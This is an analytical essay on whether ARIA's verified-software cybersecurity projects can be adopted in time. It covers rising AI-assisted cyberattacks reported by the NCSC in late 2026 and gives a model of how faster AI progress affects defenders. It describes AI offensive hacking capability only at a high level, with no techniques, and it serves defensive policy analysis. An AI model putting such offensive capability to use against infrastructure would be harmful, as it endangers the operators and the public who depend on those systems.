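ARIA's cybersecurity projects end in November 2027, about when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. ARIA's call for proposals describes adoption by infrastructure operators as the "ultimate test of success", but most of that adoption would have to come after the projects end. If owners began replacing exposed systems only then, and replaced 20 per cent of those remaining each year, about half would still be exposed in November 2030.

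They do not have to wait until then, because each team should finish a component every eight weeks. ARIA may also give a team extra money as soon as its work is ready for wide use. But ARIA accepts new teams until the end of 2026, and a team that starts early in 2027 will have time for only about five cycles. On this timetable, ARIA can show before the end of 2027 that AI makes verified components affordable, but it cannot get them into most of the places that need them.

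### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

AI capable of dangerous cyberattacks already exists and is spreading. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to better ones, with software that security testers had designed for legitimate use. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

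These tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploit old weaknesses and are easy to detect for now, and the NCSC said that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Most victims needed only to do what security staff have recommended for years, not to install verified software. This suggests that adoption already limits defence more than technology does.

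The attackers are improving. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise. The exercise had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to connect less to the internet and to patch within hours, but in 2025 the median complete fix took 43 days.

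Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports, based on the institute's measurements, that the length of attack AI can reliably carry out by itself has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during the 15 months of ARIA's longest projects.

Proofs also take far less labour than they used to, since the work on xv6 took about a thirty-fifth of the labour per line that ARIA gives for seL4. The two trends cannot simply cancel out, because owners of ordinary software have to search it again for flaws when attackers improve, while a proof stays valid until somebody changes the code or an assumption fails. Verified components therefore offer long-lasting protection, but easier proofs do not protect existing equipment, such as pump controllers, until somebody replaces it.

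Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says attackers can use AI more freely than defenders at present because their AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt does little harm to the attacker. Defensive work often has no such signal, and a mistake can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step and answer for it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon called this "an inconvenient truth".

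Formal verification removes part of this disadvantage. A proof checker gives the defender's AI feedback as clear as an attacker gets from a successful break-in, and a rejected proof harms nobody. This helps while the AI is writing the gateway, but not when somebody connects the gateway to a working water supply. The proof can show that the gateway's rules allow all the traffic the plant needs only if somebody has listed that traffic correctly.

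The NCSC still expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" if they invest and act, because they own their systems and can change them. This is compatible with Chismon's warning if attackers benefit first and defenders catch up later. Something like this happened in the 2000s, when tools such as Metasploit made hacking easier. RUSI, a London defence think tank, recalls that attackers used these tools but serious defenders soon did too, and argues that the worst disruption comes before defenders adapt. That precedent is reassuring only if society can survive the adjustment period, and defenders in the 2000s faced human attackers and had years to learn.

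### Does faster AI help?

Faster AI progress gives defenders better tools, but it also brings dangerous AI sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the defenders' work also speeds up.

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in six years at the normal pace of AI progress. Defenders need two years to build verified components and three years to install them, so they finish a year early. Now suppose AI progresses twice as fast and cuts the building time to one year, but owners still take three years to install the components. Dangerous AI arrives after three years and the defenders need four, so they finish a year late. If AI halved the installation time too, they would need two and a half years and finish six months early.

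When AI speeds up everything except installation by a factor s, the defenders finish in time only if:

arrival time / s > building time / s + installation time

which means that s must be less than (arrival time − building time) / installation time. In the example this is (6 − 2) / 3, or about 1.3. With these numbers, any greater acceleration hurts hardening, however good the new tools are.

AI could also shorten installation. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists system hardening among the tasks AI could speed up, and the British government has set aside £60m for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. That phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. Chismon thinks nobody has yet worked out how to make automatic defensive action safe enough to deploy. Until somebody does, people will have to approve changes, which will limit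 how fast they can be installed.

Faster AI can even slow repairs by finding more flaws than people can handle. Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026. Some projects have stopped paying outsiders to report flaws because they could not keep up with the backlog, according to *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Verification would help in the long run by preventing whole classes of flaw, but the engineers who would install verified components are often busy patching the old ones.

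Defenders gain more from faster progress if they get each new model before attackers do. With a three-month head start, they could find and fix many of the flaws that attackers could later find with the public model. The patching figures suggest that most owners would patch their systems in that time but a minority would not, so even a year's head start would leave some systems vulnerable. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* predicts that AI will change defence in several overlapping phases, starting with the search for flaws, but leaves open whether attack or defence will gain more.

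The answer also varies by component. For a large distributed system that today's AI cannot yet verify, better models would remove the main obstacle. For a small gateway that today's AI can already verify, further progress helps little and leaves owners less time to install it. In the example with doubled speed, a one-year pause in AI development would give the defenders just enough time to finish, as long as owners kept installing during the pause.
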